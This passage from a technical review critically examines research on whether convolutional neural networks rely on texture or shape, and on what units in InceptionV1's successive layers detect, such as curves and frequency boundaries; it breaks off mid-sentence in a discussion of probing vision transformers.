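CNNs can also learn configuration when a task requires it. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) reports that two CNNs trained to recognise faces, an Inception network and a ResNet, responded both to altered features and to altered distances between them. Almost all faces have the same parts, so the arrangement of those parts is more useful for telling people apart than for telling apart objects with different parts. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition in neural networks*, trained feedforward networks on letter patterns that could be identified from local features, configuration or both. When both were available, the networks relied more on configuration, and their sensitivity to it emerged in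 later layers. Training on ImageNet labels may not have this effect, perhaps because a network can greatly reduce its error using local evidence alone, as BagNets do.

### Dilating max-pooling

If networks make little use of global shape because they combine information over too small an area, enlarging the effective receptive field might help. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) tried this by dilating the max-pooling in a pretrained ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, so that it compared every second value rather than adjacent ones. They froze all the convolutional weights and trained only the final classifier, on six small datasets.

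They compared this network with an unaltered one and with an earlier version that had been trained on ImageNet with a dilation of 3 in its 3 × 3 convolutions.

| Dataset | Unaltered | Max-pooling dilated | Convolutions dilated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
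| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues also proposed a way to predict which datasets would benefit. They smooth each image to remove fine texture while keeping strong edges, then measure how similar the result is to the original, where 1 means identical. Sketches scored 0.999 and dog photographs 0.699. They recommend dilated max-pooling for datasets that score above 0.8, which include the first four in the table. Dilated max-pooling raised accuracy on only two of those four, although they describe the improvements on shape-dominant datasets as consistent in their abstract. The gains were small, equivalent to about 7 of the 1,400 silhouettes and 16 of the 953 traffic signs. Dilating the convolutions raised accuracy on all four datasets.

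A wider receptive field probably does not explain the effects of dilated max-pooling. The standard ResNeXt-50 has a single max-pooling layer, near the input, where neighbouring values lie two pixels apart. Doubling the spacing within its 3 × 3 window adds only 4 pixels to a theoretical receptive field more than 400 pixels wide. The change more directly affects the frozen filters that follow, because they receive a feature map unlike those they were trained on.

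This could also explain the 13-point loss on dog breeds. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so the unaltered network had already learned features suited to them, and any disturbance of its early layers would probably lower accuracy. Sawada and colleagues attribute the loss to weaker reliance on texture, but they inferred the shift towards shape from these accuracies and did not measure it separately.

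## Do convolutional networks rely on texture or on shape?

The silhouettes and outline drawings in the previous section contain no surface detail, so a network that fails on them may depend on texture or may just be unfamiliar with drawings. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, avoided this problem by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another in each test image. CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly followed the texture, while people followed the shape. Many researchers came to treat this as a general fact about CNNs. In 2025 and 2026, three groups tested this claim with other methods, and their results disagree.

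### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten in each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They added 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures showed skin or fur, and the textures for manufactured objects showed many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. All four networks in the study classified all of these images correctly.

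An algorithm called style transfer then merged an object with a texture. Like the texture synthesis in the previous section, it matches the overall statistics of a new image's activations to those of the texture image. It also makes the activations at each position resemble those of the object photograph. The researchers made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture categories, for a total of 1,280 cue-conflict images. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

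Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. This percentage, called the shape bias, was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Two further experiments tested whether the human result depended on the instructions and whether the networks' result depended on the images. In one, another ten people were told to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. In the other, the researchers used images in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette and the background was white. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced on these images.

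### Training on stylised photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the reliance on texture came from the training data, because local patterns are enough to classify much of ImageNet. They replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the altered images. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs.

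Stylisation removed much of the local evidence but not all of it. When trained and tested on stylised images, the BagNet with 9-pixel patches ranked the right class among its top five for only 10% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary photographs. The BagNet with 33-pixel patches reached 49% on stylised images. A network can therefore classify many stylised photographs using fairly local shape, so a high shape bias does not prove that it has learned global shape.

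The title of the paper goes on to claim that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The results for the four training schedules give this only partial support:

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score | Error on corrupted images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
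| Both, then photographs | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, but it was no better than the ordinary network at detecting objects or resisting these corruptions. It did better on a separate series of distortions, including added noise and reduced contrast, but worse on blurred images. The improvements in the table appeared only when the researchers trained on both collections, which doubled the number of training images. More varied data could explain these improvements, even if the network used shape no more than before.

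### Crops, colour and blur

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether networks might favour texture because convolution makes it easier to learn than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, using either the shapes or the textures as labels. In the cleanest version, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, so the two tasks were equally solvable. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letter with less data and training time. The small letters are shapes too, so this result concerns coarse and fine structure more than surfaces such as fur, but it is still good evidence that CNNs can learn the overall arrangement when the labels require it.

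Hermann and colleagues then looked for the cause in the standard ImageNet training procedure. Most researchers train on random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of the photograph's area. A small crop of a cat rarely contains the cat's outline but nearly always contains fur, so texture becomes the more reliable cue. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in the three other CNNs they trained this way.

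Altering the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. The researchers added one change after another to the training of a ResNet-50 and tested each version on the images of Geirhos and colleagues:

| Changes to training, added in order | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
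| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network followed shape more often than texture, although it was not trained on stylised images. Its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects was 30.5%, compared with 22.4% for the ordinary network. But its answer matched the shape for fewer than two fifths of the cue-conflict images, and matched neither cue for a similar share.

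Architecture had less effect on shape bias. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention over nearby positions changed it only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. Among 16 accurate ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones had a somewhat higher shape bias. Training without labels had mixed effects. The highest shape bias among ResNet-50s trained this way was 37.0%, but a ResNet-50 trained on labels with the same image alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the missing labels.

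Texture bias describes only how the networks classify images. Hermann and colleagues could still decode the shape category from the hidden layers of texture-biased networks with high accuracy. The next section discusses this result.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. The texture images, such as the rows of bottles, contain local shapes as well as surfaces. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the resulting image contains more texture than shape. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

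The results with filled silhouettes support the second objection, because the texture bias shrank when texture no longer covered the background. Nobody has tested the third objection by repeating the experiment with a different response screen.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time, rather than putting texture and shape in conflict. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and measured what share of its original accuracy each network kept. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. Twenty people saw the same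 images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of category names.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 (CNN) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
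| CLIP (transformer trained on captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The finer shuffling reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

On a 224-pixel image, the pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. A 37-pixel piece still contains a whole eye or beak, and the fine grid disrupts the overall arrangement even more than the coarse one. The experiment therefore shows that the network depends on structure that fits into 75 pixels but not into 37, which is a clearer description than "local shape". This structure includes the contours of larger parts, such as a head or a wheel, and the arrangement of neighbouring details.

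Shuffling also creates straight seams that photographs don't contain. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only the seams onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% when the pieces were shuffled as well. The rearrangement clearly matters, but the seams account for up to half of the loss at that grid size, and some of the loss at 6 × 6 must come from them too. Seams may also help explain why shuffling reduced accuracy far more than Brendel and Bethge's texture synthesis, which doesn't create seams.

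The choice of photographs may exaggerate the gap between people and networks. The researchers mostly picked images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, so the networks started from unusually favourable examples. They also counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%. When they accepted the highest-scoring category instead, the standard ResNet-50's figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36%, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

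The pattern holds beyond the 16 categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture smoothed and 24% with the pieces shuffled, and 88% of classes lost more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing. Zebras, spider webs and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

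### What the modern recipe changes

Both ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, but one kept 28% of its accuracy on finely shuffled images and the other kept 62%. The standard training lasted 100 epochs and altered the images only by random cropping and mirroring. The modern training lasted 600 epochs and added other alterations, including Mixup, CutMix, random changes of colour and geometry, and randomly erased rectangles.

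Burgert and colleagues did not test these ingredients separately, but the training settings they list suggest that CutMix is important. The modern ResNet-50 and two ConvNeXt networks, all trained with CutMix, kept 61% to 65%. EfficientNet, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV3, which have no CutMix listed, kept 22% to 42%, although the last two had long training and random erasing. ConvMixer is a partial exception, since it was trained with CutMix but kept 44%. With only seven networks, which also differ in architecture, this comparison cannot establish that CutMix made the difference.

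CutMix pastes rectangles cut from other images into training photographs, which gives a network practice both with straight seams and with naming objects from fragments, as shuffled images require. Practice with seams alone does not fully explain the modern ResNet-50's advantage on shuffled images. It did hardly better than the standard ResNet-50 when the seams of an 8 × 8 grid were copied onto intact photographs (55% against 54%), but much better when the pieces were shuffled (34% against 7%).

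### Testing each cue on its own

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the Kim who measured effective receptive fields) reexamined the cue-conflict images and the way researchers score them in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in each image. On average, people got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. A person who answers "cat" when shown a cat with elephant skin may therefore prefer shape, or may not have recognised the skin.

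Their next objection concerns the score. Shape bias is a ratio,

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores 8/(8 + 2) = 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% scores 80/(80 + 20), which is also 80%. The first network recognises almost nothing and the second always recognises one of the cues, but the ratio hides this because it leaves out every answer that matches neither.

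For the same reason, shape bias can rise when a network gets no better at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated, then trained a classifier on its features. The resulting model had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for the network trained on labels. It gave only slightly more shape answers (14.2% compared with 13.5%) but far fewer texture answers (29.8% compared with 48.2%). If it had given as many texture answers as the network trained on labels, its shape bias would have been 22.8%.

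Finally, Kim and colleagues object to limiting the answers to 16 categories. If the correct answer is "cat" and a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list turns a wrong answer into a right one. Across a range of CNNs, the limit raised correct shape answers from 4% to 20% on average, and correct texture answers from 21% to 30%. These averages correspond to an increase in shape bias from 16% to 40%. The limit therefore makes CNNs look less biased towards texture, so it cannot have produced the original finding.

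Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 images of each. For the shape classes, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture classes, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

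The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all its classes. If the correct class for image i has rank r_i, then

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i,

averaged over the N images for one cue. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Kim and colleagues report the sensitivities to shape and texture separately, as well as the ratio between them, so the two networks with a ratio of 80% would no longer look alike.

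They applied the method to 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. In the ordinary version, texture accounted for 0.49 of the total sensitivity, whereas the cue-conflict images gave a texture preference of 0.77. Mixing and masking training images raised sensitivity to both texture and shape. Adversarial training raised neither, although it had increased the shape preference measured with cue-conflict images. Networks more sensitive to either cue tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

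That last result helps to explain a contradiction in earlier studies. Gavrikov and Keuper compared networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that a higher shape bias was associated with lower accuracy. Hermann and colleagues found the opposite when they compared different architectures trained in the same way. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise or fall as accuracy improves, depending on whether sensitivity to shape or to texture grows faster.

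The value of 0.49 does not show that ResNet-50 uses the two cues equally. Shapes and textures come from different classes, so the ratio compares, for example, how well the network recognises the outline of an hourglass with how well it recognises the surface of a strawberry. Different classes, or black lines instead of white ones, could change the ratio. White outlines on black also reintroduce the problem of unfamiliar images, although CNNs identified 46% of them correctly. Kim and colleagues defend their benchmark partly by showing that training methods have the effects they expected, but this is weak support because their expectations could be wrong.

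### Matching the damage

Comparing shuffling with smoothing is fair only if both operations damage the image equally. Burgert and colleagues found that bilateral filtering left about half of a photograph's fine variation, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of its edge structure. Shuffling may therefore reduce accuracy more because it is the stronger operation, not because the networks rely more on shape. The same problem arises with frequency bands of unequal energy, as discussed in an earlier section.

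Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They measured how well the 16 categories can be told apart before and after an operation, without using the networks under test. They described each image by handcrafted features, which record the strength of detail at several scales and positions. From 800 unaltered images they then computed up to 15 combinations of these features that best separate the categories. In this space,

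J = S_B / S_W,

S_B = Σ_k n_k · ‖μ_k − μ‖²,

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) ‖z_i − μ_k‖².

Here z_i is the position of image i, μ_k is the average position of the n_k images in category k, and μ is the average of all images. S_B is large when the categories lie far apart, and S_W is large when the images within a category are scattered. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The Semantic Degradation Index is

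SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean.

An operation that leaves the categories as distinct as before has an index of 0. If J falls from 4 to 3, the index is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues applied Gaussian blur and grid distortion at many strengths, calculated the index for each, and compared the networks' accuracy where the two ranges of index values overlapped. All five CNNs, including a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion at the same index. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

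Jiang and colleagues also changed the operations themselves. They replaced patch shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly and leaves no seams, and they used Gaussian blur where the main experiment of Burgert and colleagues used a bilateral filter. At one representative strength of each operation, without any matching, four of the five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. The new operations may therefore explain much of the reversal. Grid distortion is the more likely cause, because Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur, together with rotated patches, and found much the same pattern as in their main experiment.

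Grid distortion and shuffling damage shape in different ways. Distortion gives a cat a wavy outline but leaves its ears on its head, while shuffling can move them elsewhere. Gaussian blur removes shape as well as texture. At the representative setting, a standard deviation of 2 pixels, it halves amplitudes at about 21 cycles per image. This is well inside the range of 7 to 56 cycles where Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy depends most on frequency. That range includes the contours of small parts, so some of the accuracy lost to blur must be due to lost shape.

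The index is uncertain because the researchers fitted it to the same 800 images on which they measured the clean separation. Before looking for the best combinations, they reduced the features to at most 512 components. A linear fit with 512 components would explain about 64% of the variation in the labels of 800 images even if the labels were random. Part of the clean separation may therefore be due to chance, and an operation could destroy this part without removing anything a network could use. Fitting the index on one set of images and testing it on another would show how much this matters.

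The features also depend on position. Jiang and colleagues criticise other measures of shape because moving a picture by five pixels changes them greatly without changing the object, but displaced detail could affect their own features in the same way. If the index overstates the harm done by distortion, each distortion was paired with a blur that does more damage than the distortion does, and the networks will appear to depend more on texture than they really do. Three other measures of the separation between categories gave broadly similar trends, but features from a different source would be a better check. The researchers limit their conclusion to these operations, networks, images and features.

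### Preference and reliance

These experiments ask different questions, and the same network can give a different answer to each:

| Study | Question | Result for an ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Which cue decides the answer when they conflict? | Texture, in 78% of answers that match either |
| Kim and colleagues | How well does each cue work alone? | About equally well, for the chosen classes |
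| Burgert and colleagues | How much accuracy remains when one cue is weakened? | 80% with texture smoothed, 28% with local shape disrupted |
| Jiang and colleagues | How much remains after equal estimated damage? | Less under blur than under distortion |

A classifier can always favour texture over shape when the two conflict, yet not rely on texture to classify ordinary images. Suppose it gives a class 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, then chooses the class with the most points. It always classifies a cat with elephant skin as "elephant", so its shape bias is zero. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both cues favour "cat", and the classifier is still right if either one is removed, so it does not rely on texture there. If the photograph also happens to resemble a dog enough to give "dog" 2.5 points, removing the texture causes an error but removing the shape does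 not. Reliance therefore depends on what other evidence the image contains, as well as on how the network weighs the cues.

Redundancy can also explain two effects of training that seem contradictory. With the modern training recipe, ResNet-50 lost less performance when either shape or texture was weakened, which by the suppression measure means less reliance on both. Kim and colleagues found that mixing and masking images, which are part of such recipes, made networks better at using both cues. Both results can hold because a network that can recognise an object from either cue loses less when one of them is weakened.

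Whether texture or shape appears more important depends on the method. A standard ResNet-50 loses less accuracy from smoothing than from fine shuffling, but more from blur than from smooth distortion. All four methods support the conclusion that ordinary CNNs use both texture and shape. These networks sometimes classify by shape even when texture conflicts with it, recognise many images that contain only one of the two cues, and lose accuracy when either is damaged.

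The original observation also holds as a statement about preference. On stylised cue-conflict images, ordinary ImageNet CNNs choose texture more often than shape, and people do the opposite. This is true of raw counts as well as the ratio, with or without the limit to 16 categories. The size of these preferences is less certain, because the texture covers the background and is often unrecognisable to people.

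The claim that convolution itself causes a texture bias has the least support. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the bias to the training data. Changing the training of ResNet-50 without changing its architecture raised shape bias from about 20% to 62% or 81%, and more than doubled the accuracy retained after fine shuffling. Jiang and colleagues compared architectures, not training methods, so their results are not evidence for or against an effect of training.

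## What do successive layers represent?

As mentioned in the last section, Hermann and colleagues could decode shape from the hidden layers of networks that classify mainly by texture. This is surprising under the common textbook account, in which early layers detect edges, middle layers detect textures and late layers detect objects. Some researchers have tested that account by examining the units of a single network one by one, and others by measuring what a simple readout can recover from a whole layer.

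### One network from edges to cars

*Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, studies InceptionV1, a 2014 CNN also called GoogLeNet. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks of this design classify images more by texture than by shape. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), also by Olah's group, sorts the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families. The last row of the table adds examples from deeper layers.

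| Layer | Typical units |
|---|---|
| 1 | Oriented edge filters, colour contrasts |
| 2 | Edges regardless of which side is dark |
| 3 | Lines (about a quarter of units), corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| 4 | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour, changes in fineness of detail |
| 5 | Larger curves, spirals, object boundaries, fur, eyes, crude small heads |
| Later | Rims of cups, dog heads, cars |

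Most first-layer filters resemble Gabor filters, which are short pieces of grating. Across its stripes, an edge-detecting Gabor filter has the weights

g(x) = exp(−x²/2σ²) · sin(2πfx),

where f is the frequency of the stripes and σ sets how quickly they fade out. A filter with few stripes cannot be selective for frequency. InceptionV1's first kernels are 7 pixels wide. If one of them holds a single cycle and σ is 1.75 pixels, it responds most strongly near 32 cycles per image, but it still responds at half strength or more from about 10 to 57 cycles. That is a range of two and a half octaves. The real filters are messier than the formula, which Olah and colleagues suspect is because the training signal reached the early layers poorly.

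Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs, like the kernels [1, −1] and [−1, 1] of channels A and B in the first section. Some second-layer units add the rectified outputs of such pairs, as the direction A + B does, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Their response also changes little when the edge shifts slightly. The third layer combines edges at neighbouring positions into lines, corners and curves.

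Several layers later, the network contains units for dog heads. A unit that responds to photographs of dog heads might instead be detecting snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. To check this, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) used feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise one unit's activation. For one dog-head unit, the resulting picture contained a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly as they are on a head. The next section discusses how far to trust such pictures.

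The network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately. Over three layers, the units for each direction have negative weights to the units for the other, which sharpens the difference between them. Later units add the two together and respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could instead have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. When Olah removed a unit for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. Unlike the visualisations alone, this result is evidence that the network's classifications depend on the unit.

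One unit in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The following layer spreads the car response over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car unit. The next section discusses this spreading.

### Testing the curve detectors

Most researchers accept that CNNs have edge detectors, but many doubt claims about more complex units. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose curves as a test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw. They studied ten units in the fifth layer, each of which seemed to detect curves of a different orientation. The units respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. By the rules given earlier, their receptive fields are at most 91 pixels across, so each can contain only an arc of a circle that size.

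In one test, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a curve in the orientation that one unit responds to most strongly. Crops that produced a strong response nearly always contained such a curve. But the unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the crops labelled as curves produced a weak response or none.

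The researchers argue that rare but strong responses matter more to later layers than common weak ones. They therefore weighted each activation by its size and found that good and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and misfires. To support this, they visualised which fourth-layer units had activated the curve unit, and subtle curves appeared in many of the unlabelled crops. This is weaker evidence than an independent label, because many of those fourth-layer units also detect curves, so pictures made from them tend to contain curves.

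Drawn curves gave a clearer result. The researchers varied orientation and radius and recorded each unit's activation, as neuroscientists do when they measure a neuron's tuning curve. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Each unit responded most to one orientation and less on either side of it, and as one unit's response faded, its neighbour's rose. Two gaps remained in the range of orientations, which other units that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill. (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders recover detectors for such gaps.)

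The units also responded to angles when one of the two lines had the right slope, and responded more strongly when the corner was rounder. Straight edges produced a partial response. The term "curve detector" therefore accurately describes what activates the units most, but other shapes activate them too. A change in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see could alter the activation by several standard deviations.

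The weights show how the curve units work. Each fourth-layer curve unit connects to each fifth-layer one through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. If the two units prefer similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc, so the later unit adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point of a longer one. If the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second stimulus in the main weights, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

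In the most demanding test, Olah's team built the detectors by hand, writing a small program to set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers according to their account of how lines and curves arise from edges. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) shows that the hand-built units respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, over a range of radii and orientations. They do not handle varied colours and textures as well as the trained units do. The test confirms that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect drawn curves, but not that it explains everything the trained units do on photographs.

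AlexNet, like InceptionV1, has units tuned to shape. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested AlexNet on 362 shapes from an earlier study of neurons and found units whose shape tuning resembles that of neurons in V4, an intermediate region of the visual cortex.

### Where fine detail meets a smooth surface

Curve detectors are unsurprising because neuroscientists had already found them in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes a family of units that the team had not expected. These fifteen units, in the fourth layer, respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side contains only coarse variation. In training photographs, they responded to a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background and to the metal grille of a microphone.

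To test this description, the researchers drew images with a different frequency on each side of a dividing line, varying the line's angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded only to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

The weights from the third layer explain the response. The third-layer units with the strongest weights fall into two groups, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones. All fifteen detectors use the same two groups and differ mainly in how they arrange them in space. Schubert and colleagues separated what a detector combines from where it looks by approximating its weights as

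W(c, x, y) ≈ h(c) · S_h(x, y) + l(c) · S_l(x, y).

Here c is a third-layer unit, h(c) and l(c) are its shares in the fine and coarse groups, and S_h and S_l are the weights of those groups at each position. S_l is close to −S_h, so if H and L are the total responses of the fine and coarse groups at a position, the detector roughly computes the sum of S_h · (H − L) over all positions.

If S_h is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, then fur on the left (H = 1, L = 0) and a blurred lawn on the right (H = 0, L = 1) give a sum of 1 + 1 = 2. Fur on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0. Fur on the right and lawn on the left give −2, which rectification turns into zero, so detecting that arrangement requires a map with the opposite signs.

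To confirm that the two groups respond to frequency in general rather than to particular patterns, the researchers tested each combined direction on single-frequency textures. The fine direction responded to high frequencies and the coarse one to low frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation.

High-low frequency detectors help the network find where objects end. When a camera focuses on an animal, the background blurs, so the fineness of detail changes at the animal's outline even where brightness and colour do not. Of the 20 fifth-layer units with the strongest weights to these detectors, eight detect boundaries of some kind. They combine the change in frequency with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Their response mostly doesn't depend on which side has the finer detail, because either side may be the object. Some units have negative weights to the detectors instead, which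 lets them respond to regions that continue without a break.

A change in frequency is only a clue to a boundary, and the detectors also respond to watermark text and to the brushed metal beside an MP3 player's screen. But this clue makes texture and shape harder to separate. Smoothing an animal's fur removes texture and some of the evidence for the animal's outline, so experiments that smooth surfaces to isolate texture, such as those of Burgert and colleagues, may also weaken shape cues.

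Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, each between 29% and 33% of the way through its network. They also found candidate units in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes instead of objects. These are selected examples, and Olah and colleagues described as anecdotal their own evidence that different networks develop the same features.

### Shape and texture in the same layers

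In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues take the decoding result of Hermann and colleagues and a 2021 study by Islam and colleagues to mean that the hidden layers contain information about both shape and texture. On this reading, the preference for texture arises mainly in the final classifier, which ordinary training teaches to prioritize texture.

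This result fits the experiments in the previous section, where changing the training images but not the architecture greatly changed shape bias. It does not fully separate the classifier from the layers below it, because the two are trained together. A readout trained to name shapes can also use weak signals that the original classifier did not need. The decoding result shows that these networks do not discard shape early on, but their hidden layers may still represent texture more strongly than shape.

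### Spatial frequency in the hidden layers

*Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) measured how well a linear readout can recover an image's frequency content at different depths of a network. The study tested only vision transformers, so its results are indirect evidence about CNNs. For 10,000 photographs each from ImageNet and COCO, Kitessa and Zhao divided the spectrum into 12 bands, equally wide in octaves, and calculated each band's share of the energy. Using 80% of the photographs, they trained a weighted sum of the activations to predict that share, then correlated its predictions with the true values on the other 20%.

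| Stage | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, averaged over positions | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Middle layer | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Last layer | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Output | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

These are average correlations over the 12 bands for ImageNet. In all three models, frequency content was easiest to read in the middle.

Kitessa and Zhao attribute the low scores in the first layer to each position covering only a patch of 14 or 32 pixels. But the readout may be the main obstacle. The first layer of these models applies filters without rectification, so its average over positions is a weighted sum of pixels, and so is any linear readout of it. Energy doesn't depend on the sign of a grating. The bar 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 and its negative 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 have the same energy at every frequency, but if a weighted sum is higher for one than for uniform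 grey, it is lower by the same amount for the other. A linear readout can therefore predict energy only through accidental associations, such as skies in photographs being both bright and smooth. A linear readout can recover energy once a network adds up rectified filters of opposite sign, as InceptionV1 does in its second layer. InceptionV1's directions for fine and coarse texture, which use third-layer units, suggest that a similar readout would work early in a CNN too.

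The later decline is a different matter. A layer with fewer values usually holds less readable information, whatever the network has learned, so Kitessa and Zhao estimated how much loss to expect from that alone. In CLIP, a final learned step reduces the last layer's 1,024 values to 768, or 768 to 512 in the smaller model. They replaced this step with 20 random projections to the same number of values and measured the average loss. For each band, the excess loss is

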